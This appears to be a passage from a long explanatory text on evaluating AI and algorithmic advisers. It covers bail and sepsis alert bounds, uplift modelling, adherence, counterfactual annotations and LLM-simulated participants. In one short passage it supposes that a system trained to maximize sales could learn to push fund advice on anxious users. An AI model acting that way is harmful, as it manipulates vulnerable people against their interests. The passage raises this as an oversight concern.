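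Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Dane County bail data. They used the real characteristics and risk scores of 1,891 people but simulated how a judge would respond to alerts and whether each person would come to court. The outcome is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a person comes to court, with a small penalty for bail.

In two of the experiments, a simulated trial had already compared giving no alerts with giving alerts for people who scored above 3 out of 6. In the other two, the researchers had only records from before any alerts existed.

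| New system | People flagged | Width with Chen and Oberst's method | Width with the extension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts above 1, after a trial | 80% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Different risk score, after a trial | 46% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Alerts above 3, no trial | 28% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Alerts above 1, no trial | 80% | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Without a trial, the width of the bounds under Chen and Oberst's method equals the share of people flagged, because nobody has seen how an alert affects them. The extension made the bounds 43% to 67% narrower. In the first experiment, the researchers found that this narrowing came mainly from using the correct answers. Measuring performance separately by age group did not narrow the older method's bounds.

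The true value was inside the bounds every time. But the simulated judge responded more strongly to a more precise system, as the theory assumes, so this result shows little about how real judges behave. The bounds are also wide. For the lower threshold after a trial, they run from 0.43 to 0.76, so an effect of a few points could easily go undetected.

Real bail records would bring back the problem of selective labels, because the correct answer is whether someone would miss court without bail, and the records can't show that for people on bail. When Zhang and colleagues hid the answers for these people in the experiment with alerts above 3, the width of the bounds rose from 0.14 to 0.20. The bounds still contained the true value, but this wasn't guaranteed, because the missing answers violated the method's assumptions.

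### Tests that can refute the assumptions

A trial can show that these assumptions are false. To test whether "no alert" is neutral, the hospital can compare patients who triggered no alert with similar patients in hospitals without the system. If 90% of medium-score patients survived without the system but only 86% did with it, and chance couldn't explain the gap, clinicians may be taking the lack of an alert as an all-clear. In Penda's clinics, the lack of a warning was probably not neutral either, because clinicians had learned from earlier warnings to avoid common mistakes.

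Testing the effect of performance requires at least two models of different quality. The analyst selects patients for whom both models give the same output and checks whether those treated with the better model did worse. If so, Chen and Oberst's assumption is false. Zhang and colleagues' version of the assumption separates right outputs from wrong ones. It fails if patients treated with the better model do worse when its output is right or better when its output is wrong.

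The analyst tests the assumption that correct predictions never do harm by looking at patients for whom one model was right and another was wrong. If these patients did better with the wrong prediction than with the correct one, the assumption is false. This could happen if clinicians tend to do the opposite of what a model suggests.

Passing a test doesn't prove an assumption, because the tests compare averages while the assumptions apply to every patient. Suppose switching to a better model that raises the same alerts saves three patients in 100 but causes two others to die. Average survival rises by one percentage point, so the assumption passes the test even though better performance harmed two patients.

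The tests also cover only the models in the trial. A later model may make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and clinicians may respond to it in ways that no trial has recorded. In a small trial, the tests can miss a violation by chance.

If the data contradict an assumption, an analyst can still use the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest dropping that assumption and using the lowest and highest possible outcomes for the patients whose limits depended on it. This makes the bounds wider.

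### Trial several models at once

Chen and Oberst recommend trials of several models that differ in both their outputs and their performance. In the sepsis example, a third set of hospitals could use the lower threshold, which would show how patients with medium scores fare after an alert. This would also let the hospital compare two models on the patients they both flag, which it can't do when only one model raises alerts.

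Ideally, a future model will perform better than one trialled model and worse than another, so that the trial data give both a lower and an upper limit on outcomes under the new model. If 84% of high-score patients survive after an alert from the worse model and 86% survive after one from the better model, between 84% and 86% should survive after the same alert from a model in between. All the trialled models have to be good enough that clinicians take them seriously.

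However, fewer hospitals test each model, so the results are less precise. Fosset and colleagues suggest borrowing from platform trials, which can add new treatments while they are running. A hospital network could add each new version of an adviser as it appeared and keep comparing it with the older ones.

### Recruit only where the models disagree

If the bounds are too wide, a new trial can concentrate on the cases the old one doesn't cover. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a design called BRIDGE that does this for models that identify high-risk patients. It reuses data on patients whom both the old and the new model flag, and recruits new patients whom only the new model flags. The estimated effect of treating the patients flagged by the new model is

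effect = c × effect where both models flag + (1 − c) × effect where only the new one does

where c is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also flags.

The researchers simulated a trial of Mirai, a model that estimates breast cancer risk from mammograms. Women in the top 5% of risk would either receive an additional MRI scan or continue with ordinary mammograms. The trial would need 20,392 women to reliably detect a 30% reduction in advanced cancer. An older model also flagged 46.6% of Mirai's high-risk women. If a trial of that model had already been completed, the new trial could reuse 9,503 of its records and would need only 10,889 new women. Reusing the records would save about $2.85 million on scans alone.

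Savings like this depend on how similar the models are. Two sepsis models that differed only in whether they used facts such as age and sex had an overlap of 64.8%. Mirai's overlap with a model trained to estimate breast density instead of cancer risk was only 2.5%.

Nercessian and colleagues assume that the same output leads to the same outcome whichever model produced it. This assumption is easier to defend in their design because the trial randomizes the scan itself among flagged women. A scan should find a tumour equally well whichever model prompted it, as long as clinicians follow the assigned plan. If clinicians could ignore the model's recommendation, differences in how much they trust each model would matter. The researchers' checklist therefore includes comparing how often clinicians overrode the model in each trial.

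Old data can also become unrepresentative for reasons unrelated to the model. If more high-risk women now take tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, fewer of them will develop it than in the earlier trial. The checklist covers such changes in patients and treatments, and changes in how researchers define and measure outcomes.

### Advisers that write freely

Two chatbots' replies rarely match word for word, so an analyst would have to compare features of the replies, such as M or S, as with logged messages. Fosset and colleagues add that because language models' answers vary, it is hard to specify in advance what a trial is testing.

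It is also unclear what a neutral reply would be. A savings assistant that declines to recommend anything may make the user suspicious of the fund or prompt her to ask another AI. The bounds still work without a neutral output, but the users who had no assistant then provide much less information.

Many personal questions have no known correct answer, so Zhang and colleagues' main assumption is of little use for them. Whether Ruth should have moved her savings depends on her plans and on what the market does later. If she would have been content with either choice, neither M nor S was a mistake. When someone asks whether to leave a partner, the advice may even change which choice turns out to be right.

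A single performance number may not capture trust in a chatbot either. Users seldom see its accuracy, and they may trust a new version more because it sounds confident or remembers their family. Asking users how trustworthy the chatbot is might miss such a change, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

An overseer can still set bounds on what people decide without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a new savings assistant says S to anxious users and M to confident ones, and users trust it more than the old one. If greater trust never makes people less likely to follow advice, at most 10% of the anxious users and at least 70% of the confident ones would move their savings. Overall, between 35% and 55% of users would move, compared with 40% if they trusted both assistants equally.

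These bounds are wrong if users trust the new assistant less. The company could check by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and having both versions send the same message. If more people move after M and more stay after S when the new version sends the message, users are giving its advice more weight.

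## Find out whose decisions the advice changes

M raises the share of users who move their savings by 15 percentage points on average, but by 20 points among anxious users and only 10 among confident ones. Marketers call this change in the probability of a decision uplift:

u(x) = P(move | M, x) − P(move | S, x)

where x is the kind of user. A company that only predicts who will move after M would rank the confident users first, at 70% against 30%. If it could send M to just 500 of its 1,000 users and sent S to the rest, choosing the confident ones would gain it 50 movers, and choosing the anxious ones would gain it 100.

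### Customers who would have bought anyway

Radcliffe and Surry's *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* describes how companies around 1996 decided whom to mail. They used "response" models, which predict who will buy after receiving a letter, but many of those people would have bought without it. When US Bank mailed the 30% of customers its response model ranked highest, it gained almost no extra sales. An uplift model, which predicts how much a letter changes each person's chance of buying, picked a different 30%, who produced 90% of the extra sales the bank got from mailing everyone.

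A mobile phone company was losing 9% of its customers a year. When it sent every customer an offer to stay, the loss rose to 10%. According to *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020), the loss fell to 7.8% when the company contacted only the 30% of customers that an uplift model selected. Radcliffe and Surry sold uplift modeling software, so these are probably among its best results.

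*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) defines the four response types that marketers sort people into. Persuadables act only if prompted, sure things act whether or not they are prompted, lost causes never act, and do-not-disturbs act only if left alone. If S takes the place of silence in the savings example, a do-not-disturb is someone who would move after S but not after M.

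The phone company evidently had many do-not-disturbs. If nothing else changed between the two campaigns, contacting the other 70% of customers lost the company 2.2% of its whole customer base, so at least that share left only because of the offer.

### Five ways to estimate uplift

With only two kinds of users, an analyst can compare M with S within each kind. But real logs describe people by hundreds of traits, and few users share all of them, so she needs a model. The methods below all work on the original savings log, in which anxious users had a 20% chance of receiving M and confident users had an 80% chance.

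The simplest method is to fit a separate model for each piece of advice. The analyst uses the recipients of M to estimate how likely each kind of user is to move, does the same with the recipients of S, and subtracts the second estimate from the first. Radcliffe and Surry report that this fails badly in all but the simplest cases. Each model is fitted to predict moving, and the traits that predict moving may not be the ones that make people responsive to advice. The models' errors can also add up. If one model's estimate is 3 points too high and the other's is 3 points too low, the uplift is off by 6 points, which is large next to the 10-point difference between anxious and confident users.

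The transformed outcome turns each user's decision into a rough estimate of uplift. A user who moved after M scores 1 divided by the propensity of M, a user who moved after S scores −1 divided by the propensity of S, and everyone who stayed scores zero. Among the 500 anxious users, the 30 who moved after M score 1/0.2 = 5 and the 40 who moved after S score −1/0.8 = −1.25, so the average is (150 − 50)/500 = 0.20, the true uplift. The analyst can then train any ordinary prediction model on these scores. A single score is a poor estimate, since nobody's chance of moving can rise by 500 percentage points, so the model needs many users to average out the noise.

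The doubly robust learner reduces the noise by starting from the two separate models and correcting their errors with the propensities, as in doubly robust estimation of a policy's value. Yang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases*, give the formula. For a user who heard M, the score is

μ̂(M, x) − μ̂(S, x) + (r − μ̂(M, x)) / e(x)

where r is 1 if she moved, μ̂ is a predicted chance of moving and e(x) is the propensity of M. With accurate predictions, an anxious user who moved after M scores 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.70/0.2 = 3.7 instead of 5. For a user who heard S, the correction is −(r − μ̂(S, x)) / (1 − e(x)). The anxious users' scores still average 0.20.

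The R-learner removes everything that a user's traits predict about both the advice and the decision, and compares what is left. Of all anxious users, 20% received M and 14% moved. Those who received M therefore got 0.8 more of it than expected, and they moved 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 more often than expected. The ratio, 0.16/0.8, is again 0.20. For many kinds of users at once, the R-learner looks for the function u that minimizes

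Σᵢ (ξᵢ − νᵢ u(xᵢ))²

where ξᵢ is the unexpected part of user i's decision and νᵢ the unexpected part of the advice.

A causal forest searches for groups that respond differently to a treatment. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) draws 3,000 random samples of its data and grows a decision tree on each. Each tree repeatedly splits people in two, for example by age, choosing splits that make the estimated effects differ as much as possible between the groups, until the groups become too small. To estimate the effect for one person, the forest compares treated and untreated people, giving the most weight to those who most often end up in her group.

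Such a search easily finds differences that are due only to chance. Suppose M had the same 15-point effect on everyone, and a tree divided 1,000 users into 20 groups of 50, with half of each group hearing M. On average, the group with the highest estimate would show an effect of about 41 points. "Honest" forests prevent this by never using a person's decision to set that person's weight. In *Significance-First Splitting*, Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh (2026) point out that Radcliffe and Surry's trees find subgroups directly but don't provide valid statistical inference.

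### The Qini curve

Nobody can check an uplift prediction against the truth for one person, but a company can check whether a ranking puts the right people first. Suppose it gives M to 1,000 new users at random and S to another 1,000, with equal numbers of anxious and confident users in both groups. For any top share of a ranking, the Qini curve shows

movers after M − (users who heard M / users who heard S) × movers after S

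This is the number of extra movers that M produced among the users who heard it.

| Share of the ranking included | Anxious first | Random order | Confident first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 80% | 130 | 120 | 110 |
| 100% | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The curves for all rankings end at the same point, because everyone is included by then. The Qini coefficient is the area between a ranking's curve and the line for a random order. If the share runs from 0 to 1, the coefficient is 12.5 when anxious users come first and −12.5 when confident users do. When some people are do-not-disturbs, the curve can rise above its endpoint and then fall. For every 1,000 customers, the phone company's curve would reach 12 customers saved at 30% and end at 10 lost.

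The test needs randomized data. In the original log, the assistant gave M mostly to confident users. The same formula applied to that log gives 30 − (100/400) × 40 = 20 for the anxious half and 280 − (400/100) × 60 = 40 for the confident half, so the worse ranking looks better. An analyst who knows the propensities can correct this by weighting. The test data must also be separate from the data used to fit the model, because a model that has fit chance differences will appear to predict them.

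### Reminders for students

Athey and colleagues tested several rankings on a real experiment. In 2017, the City University of New York and ideas42 sent reminders to a random half of 25,167 community college students who hadn't yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers fitted each model on nine tenths of the students and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone.

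Reminding a random half of the students would achieve half of that gain. Reminding the half least likely to apply on their own, who seem to need help most, would achieve less than a third. Reminding the half chosen by the causal forest would achieve 68%. A text message was apparently enough to prompt students who were already close to applying, but rarely swayed those who were unlikely to apply.

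A simpler model did slightly better than the forest, at 75%. It predicts how likely each student is to apply without a reminder and assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Under that assumption, reminders have the most effect on students whose chance of applying is near 50%. The model worked because the effects were too noisy for the forest to estimate well and the assumption was roughly right. In the savings example, the same assumption would put the confident users first, because their 60% chance of moving after S is closer to 50% than the anxious users' 10%.

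The forest also exaggerated the differences between students. When it predicted that one group would gain 10 points more than another, the actual difference was about 6 to 8 points. A model can therefore help choose whom to remind even if nobody should take its individual numbers literally.

### Metrics that fail when the data are biased

Yang and colleagues tested whether three common metrics rank uplift models correctly when the data don't come from a clean experiment. They took the characteristics of 64,000 customers from a real email campaign and simulated the customers' responses, so they knew every true effect. Nine models each picked the 30% of customers they ranked highest, and the researchers ordered the models by the true average effect among those customers. They then measured the correlation between this order and the order each metric gave using only observable data, where 1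 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Metric, for the top 30% of customers | Random treatment | Strong selection | Half of the traits missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple difference between treated and untreated | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Area under the uplift curve | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

"Strong selection" means that the customers' traits largely determined who received the treatment. Yang and colleagues conclude that the first two metrics are more reliable than the Qini coefficient. But the Qini coefficient already did poorly with random treatment, so bias isn't its only problem. Also, with nine models, a few swapped places in the ranking change the correlation a lot. The simple difference can also be unreliable, since its correlation for the top 70% of customers was −0.17 under strong selection.

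The U-learner was also unstable. It divides the unexpected part of the decision by the unexpected part of the treatment, which produces enormous values when the treatment was almost certain. On a second dataset, from a bank, its typical error rose from 2.8 with random treatment to 73.9 under moderate selection. The closely related R-learner avoids this division, and its error stayed below 2.9.

Accurate predictions didn't guarantee good choices. Under strong selection in the email data, the model with the smallest errors picked customers with an average effect of 1.58, while the average effect for the other eight models ranged from 2.63 to 2.71. The researchers measured each model's errors only among the customers it had picked, so a model could look accurate if it picked people whose effects were small and easy to predict.

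### How many people changed their minds?

Uplift is an average over similar people, so it doesn't show how many of them the advice influenced. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website with two versions, each of which gets clicks from half of the users who see it. Switching from one version to the other may affect nobody, or it may make half of the users click and stop the other half from clicking.

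In the savings example, 50% of users would move after M and 35% after S. The persuadables, who would move only after M, must therefore outnumber the do-not-disturbs, who would move only after S, by 15% of all users. The share of do-not-disturbs can't be negative, so at least 15% of users are persuadable. Persuadables move after M and stay after S, so their share can't exceed the 50% who move after M or the 65% who stay after S. Their share is therefore between 15% and 50%.

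Knowing who is anxious narrows the range. Among anxious users, the persuadable share is at least 30 − 10 = 20% and at most 30%, the share who move after M. Among confident users, it is at least 70 − 60 = 10% and at most 40%, the share who stay after S. Since the two groups are equally large, the limits for all users are (20 + 10)/2 = 15% and (30 + 40)/2 = 35%.

The shares of the other three types also have upper and lower limits. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) gives the formula for sure things. If p is the share who move after M and q is the share who move after S, the share who would move either way is between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

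| Response type | Share of all users | Share once user type is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuadables (move only after M) | 15–50% | 15–35% |
| Sure things (move after both) | 0–35% | 15–35% |
| Lost causes (stay after both) | 15–50% | 30–50% |
| Do-not-disturbs (move only after S) | 0–35% | 0–20% |

The share of persuadables is exactly 15% only if M never deters anyone who would have moved after S. Kallus proves that data alone can determine such a share only in degenerate cases, where everyone with the same recorded traits responds identically to at least one of the two options. Recording more traits can help determine the share, but running a larger trial doesn't.

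The same reasoning gives a partial answer about Ruth, who is anxious, heard S and stayed. Of every 100 anxious users, 90 would stay after S, and between 20 and 30 of those 90 would have moved after M. So between 22% and 33% of people with Ruth's record would have moved if they had heard M.

### Whom to advise, and whom to press

Companies already use uplift models to decide what each user gets. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that serves hundreds of millions of people at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The model uses data from a randomized trial to estimate how different recommendation strategies change each user's behaviour, such as watch time and the number of videos viewed. The platform applies a strategy to a user if the predicted changes, weighted by their value,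 exceed a threshold.

An overseer can use the same scores to find the groups that an adviser sways most. In the savings example, she would learn that mistakes in the assistant's advice affect twice as many decisions among anxious users, and could require more careful warnings for them. But a company that earns a commission on the fund would learn from the same scores to push M on anxious users. A system trained to maximize sales could learn to do this without anyone calculating a score.

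*Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) shows how easily such scores can be used to guide sales. An insurer's campaign had an uplift of about 6 points among the 20% of clients with the highest scores, and about minus 6 points among the 20% with the lowest. The calculation does not include whether clients benefited. The paper also profiles the persuadable clients, who had higher credit scores, were slightly older and had more to insure.

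### Who overrides the advice

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reviews field studies of people who work with algorithms. In one, merchants at a car parts retailer overrode an algorithm's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%. Their changes helped with products whose sales were growing, for which the algorithm had little past data, but did harm with products in decline. Warehouse workers at Alibaba sometimes chose smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended because they could see that an item would fold. In laboratory studies, experts were especially inclined to trust their own judgement, and people accepted an algorithm more readily when they had some control over its output.

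Whether people resist advice also depends on what it recommends. In the bail trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge rejected recommendations for cash bail far more often than recommendations for a signature bond. Such rejection rates don't measure the advice's influence, and neither do the rates at which people followed advice in the AI Security Institute's trial.

Following advice more often doesn't always improve decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess had 1,083 people decide whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants saw which role each applicant wanted and could tell from a chart that all the engineers were good. The algorithm was given only each applicant's personality type.

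| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Participant departed from the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best guess about all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best guess about non-engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Best guess about all, withheld for some | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best guess about non-engineers, withheld for some | 80.1% | 28.2% |

An algorithm that ignored the engineers gave wrong advice about some of them, but participants often knew to overrule it. Its advice about the other applicants was better. Participants followed the algorithm less often and made better decisions. Withholding advice also worked, because it left some decisions to participants who knew the role.

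### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet design recommendations that account for partial adherence. In their model, a person follows the adviser with probability θ and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. If b is the share of users who would move on their own, then θ + (1 − θ)b move after M and (1 − θ)b move after S. The difference is θ, so adherence equals uplift in this model. θ is 20% for anxious users and 10% for confident ones. The model excludes do-not-disturbs.

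Following half of a good plan can be worse than following none of it. Suppose a fund earns a saver $100 if she holds on when prices fall, but costs her $1,000 if she panics and sells. Without advice, she would never buy the fund, and if she owned it, she would sell when prices fell. The assistant advises her to buy and later to hold, and she has an 80% chance of following each piece of advice. She then has a 64% chance of gaining $100 and a 16% chance of losing $1,000, for an average loss of $96. The plan helps her on average only if she follows each step more than about 91% of the time, so an adviser that considers how often she follows advice would tell her to leave her savings where they are.

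Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any level of adherence below 100%, there are situations where the plan that would be best for a perfectly obedient person does arbitrarily more harm than no advice. In other situations, partial adherence helps because the person's own habits correct a flaw in the algorithm's plan. If the adherence level is known, standard optimization methods can find the best recommendation. But adherence may change with the recommendations. An adviser that gives people only advice they are likely to take may earn more trust, or may lead them to stop checking its advice.

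Alibaba took a simpler approach and predicted which box recommendations workers would probably overrule. Changing those recommendations in advance reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

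## Fill in missing responses with predictions

Alibaba could predict which box recommendations workers would overrule because it had records of workers overruling similar ones. When few or no people have received a piece of advice, a company might ask an expert or a language model to predict how people would have responded. For example, a model could read the file of each of the 400 anxious users who heard S and estimate how likely she would have been to move her savings if she had heard M instead.

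Filling in missing responses with predictions is sound if some similar people did hear M and the analyst uses their real decisions to correct the predictions. Without such decisions, the estimate is only as accurate as the uncorrected predictions.

### Players who meet an unfamiliar adviser

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, tested how well a model predicts people's responses to advisers absent from its training data. They released a phone game in which a bot plays a travel agent. In each of ten rounds, the bot has seven scored reviews of a hotel and sends the player the text of one. The player earns a point for going to a hotel with an average score of at least 8 or avoiding a worse one.

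The bots follow simple rules. One always sends the best review, and another sends the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. The researchers trained their models on 71,579 decisions by 210 players who faced six bots, then used them to predict 15,625 decisions by 35 other players who faced six different bots.

The researchers also added simulated players, who met bots whose rules were drawn from all 1,179 that the researchers' scheme allows. A simulated player sometimes trusts a bot whose recent reviews matched the hotels, sometimes goes by how favourable the review text sounds, and sometimes guesses. Over time, the player makes the right decision more often.

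| Training data | Accuracy, all decisions | Accuracy, hard decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real players | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Simulated players | 78.6% | – |
| Both | 83.6% | 60.8% |

Hard decisions are those on which 15 copies of the model disagreed. Each copy started from a different random point and was trained on data from real players. The simulated players helped only if they improved with experience, as real players do.

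The best model still mispredicted one decision in six, and the test was fairly easy in one respect. The new bots chose from the same hotels' reviews as the old ones, and their rules were among those the simulated players could encounter. People's decisions would probably be harder to predict if a bot made a new kind of argument.

Accurate predictions of decisions don't guarantee a good estimate of the advice's effect either. An analyst who knows only whether a user is anxious or confident will be right most often if she predicts that all confident users move and all anxious users stay. Her predictions will be correct for 70% of users after M and 75% after S. But she makes the same predictions for both messages, so she will estimate the effect of M at zero instead of 15 points. She can avoid this mistake by predicting each user's chance of moving, such as 30%, instead of a yes or no.

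### Ask what the person would have done

A counterfactual annotation is an expert's or a model's prediction of the response to an option that nobody took in a logged case. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows that adding annotations to the log as extra cases can bias an estimate even if every annotation is correct. In its example, half of the cases turn out well and half badly, whatever anyone does. If an expert adds one annotation for each case that turned out well and none for the others, good outcomes make up two thirds of the enlarged log, so the estimated success rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

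Their remedy is to give each person a total weight of one and divide it between her real response and her annotations. If every missing response has an annotation and all options get equal weight, the estimate becomes

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) rᵢ + Σ π(a | xᵢ) gᵢ(a) ]

where the inner sum runs over the advice that user i did not receive and gᵢ(a) is her annotation for advice a. For "M to everyone", this means using the real decisions of those who heard M and the annotations of everyone else.

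Suppose an expert correctly says that 70% of confident users would move after M, but says 50% for anxious users instead of 30%. The estimate is

(30 + 400 × 0.5 + 280 + 100 × 0.7) / 1000 = 0.58

which is 8 points too high. Tang and Wiens give a formula for this error, which here is the share of anxious users, times the share of them who didn't hear M, times the expert's mistake, or 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2.

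They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients, using annotations from the simulator instead of clinicians. Perfect annotations reduced the typical error in a policy's estimated value from 0.113 to 0.013. When the annotations assumed that later treatment would follow the old policy instead of the new one, the error was 0.070. Adding perfect annotations as extra cases raised the error to 0.128, which was worse than using no annotations.

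### Keep annotations out of the correction

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combines annotations with the doubly robust estimator, which starts from a response model and corrects it with weighted real responses. The annotations can go into the response model, the correction or both.

In the savings example, a response model fitted to the expert's answers as if they were real decisions predicts that (30 + 200)/500 = 46% of anxious users move after M. Its predictions for confident users are correct, so its average prediction is 58%. But it predicts 46 movers among the 100 anxious users who heard M, and only 30 moved. Each of those 100 users represents five, so the correction is −80 users, or −8 points, and the estimate is the correct 50%. If the correction also includes the annotations, they offset the gap found in the real responses, and the estimate returns to 58%.

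Mandyam and colleagues prove that the first version is unbiased no matter how biased the annotations are, if the propensities are known, overlap holds, and the response model comes from separate data. The expert's mistake then reduces only precision. Here it raises the standard error to 2.7 points, from 2.6 with a perfect response model.

Overlap is the hardest condition to meet. If the assistant had never said M to an anxious user, nothing in the log could correct the expert's prediction, and the estimate would be 60%. Researchers are therefore most tempted to use annotations for the users whose annotations they cannot check for errors.

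### Annotations from language models

Expert annotations are expensive, so *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) got annotations from language models instead. The models used hospital records to predict a patient's blood potassium or sodium after a different dose, and a formula turned the predicted level into a score. The annotations helped most when the old and new policies gave very different doses, reducing the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The improvement levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining two language models did no better than using the best one.

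These results may not carry over to advice. The researchers chose treatments with fairly predictable effects on the body, while a saver's response to a recommendation depends on many things that aren't in any file. The researchers also didn't know the true propensities, so they used the direct method, which doesn't correct for biased annotations.

More annotations can make an estimate worse. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) calculates which annotations are worth buying when sources differ in cost, bias and noise. It uses annotations only in the response model, so biased annotations make the estimate less precise without shifting it.

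Suppose the response model has 100 real decisions by anxious users who heard M, and the expert would predict 50% for each additional user. The researchers' formula gives about five as the best number of these annotations to add. Five reduce the model's squared error by 5%, because they reduce random error in the average more than they bias it. Adding 12 or more makes the model less accurate than adding none. If the model had only five real decisions, five annotations would halve its squared error.

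In a simulated clinic, spreading a budget over four invented sources of predictions cut the estimate's squared error by 20.58%. With three real language models and data from a tutoring website, the reduction was 10.77%, about what 12% more data would achieve. These reductions fell to 19.13% and 8.47% when the researchers had to estimate each source's quality from a small pilot. In the tutoring test, the models predicted how long students would take to answer, and a formula supplied the rest of the outcome. The method still requires overlap between the advice policy that produced the data and the one being evaluated.

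### Correct the average prediction

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses the same idea when an analyst has many predictions and a few real responses. She averages the predictions over all cases and adds the average error on the cases with real responses:

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here f is the prediction, N is the total number of cases, and n is the number with real responses. OTROPE, which estimates how people would rate a new chatbot's replies, has the same structure.

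Suppose the savings company gives M to 100 randomly chosen users, and 50 of them move. A language model predicts that 50% of anxious users and 70% of confident ones would move, which averages to 60% across all 1,000 users. It therefore predicts 60 movers among the 100 users, which is 10 too many. Subtracting 10 percentage points from 60% gives the correct 50%.

Without a model, the 100 real decisions would have given an estimate of 50%, with a standard error of 5.0 points. The predictions reduce the standard error to 4.7 points, about as much as 13 more real decisions would. Even predictions that matched the true chances of 30% and 70% would reduce it only to 4.6.

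*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) explains that an analyst who skips the correction and treats predictions as real responses can get a biased estimate and a misleading confidence interval.

### Real responses from the wrong adviser

The correction works because the 100 users are a random sample of the people the analyst wants to know about, and all of them heard M. If she instead used the 500 users in the original log who heard M, four fifths of her sample would be confident users. The model predicts that 330 of these 500 would move, and 310 did, so its average error is only 4 points and the corrected estimate is 56%. This correction is too small because the log contains too few of the anxious users, whose responses the model predicts wrongly.

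Weighting by the propensities corrects this and gives 50% again. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method has a version for such differences. They tested it on the relationship between age and income in census data, where one of the two samples overrepresented women. It needed 177 real responses to detect the relationship, compared with 282 for the usual method. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that earlier methods handle only some such cases and proposes more general methods.

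No weighting helps if the old adviser never gave the new advice. If it said only S and the model predicts responses to S perfectly, the measured error is zero and the estimate for M stays at 60%. The correction also fails if people trust the new adviser more or less than the old one, because the real responses reveal only the model's error for the old one.

### Language models in place of participants

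Researchers have compared language models with human participants in many published experiments, and the models often get the direction of an effect right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the largest comparison, which covered 156 studies, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But their simulated responses also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where humans had shown none. If a company's advice had no influence on people, a check using such a model would often wrongly indicate that it did.

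Models are worse at predicting whose decisions will change than at predicting the average effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites the same research, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of main effects but only 46–63% of interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when M affects anxious users differently from confident ones.

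The size of simulated effects is also unreliable. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), simulated participants missed the direction of half of the effects found in human studies. When human effects close to zero were excluded, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and overestimates were more common than underestimates.

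A model can produce realistic responses and still get the effect wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate messages. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to human data, but the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions'. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers increased the error in the estimated effects in 8 of 9 comparisons.

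The models predicted people's actions less accurately than their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the human participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. The model seems to infer actions from attitudes, which are a poor guide to whether someone will follow advice.

### A payment for getting vaccinated

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of real behaviour in two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, using official vaccination records. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants whose data the researchers had set aside for testing. Four models trained on related experiments and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Their training data contained little useful evidence about cash payments, partly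 because of a labelling error.

GPT-4o, without extra training, came close with 4.2 points. However, its training data may have included the published results, and it did badly on the second experiment, in rural Ghana.

The researchers also trained the models on a pilot sample, which was a fifth of each experiment's data. The predicted vaccination rates were then close to the real ones, but the predicted effects mostly copied the pilot's chance errors or shrank them towards zero. In Ghana, the pilot was so noisy that it showed a large cash payment reducing vaccination by 6.9 points, while the remaining data showed an increase of 11.2. Predicting no effect would have been more accurate than relying on the pilot.

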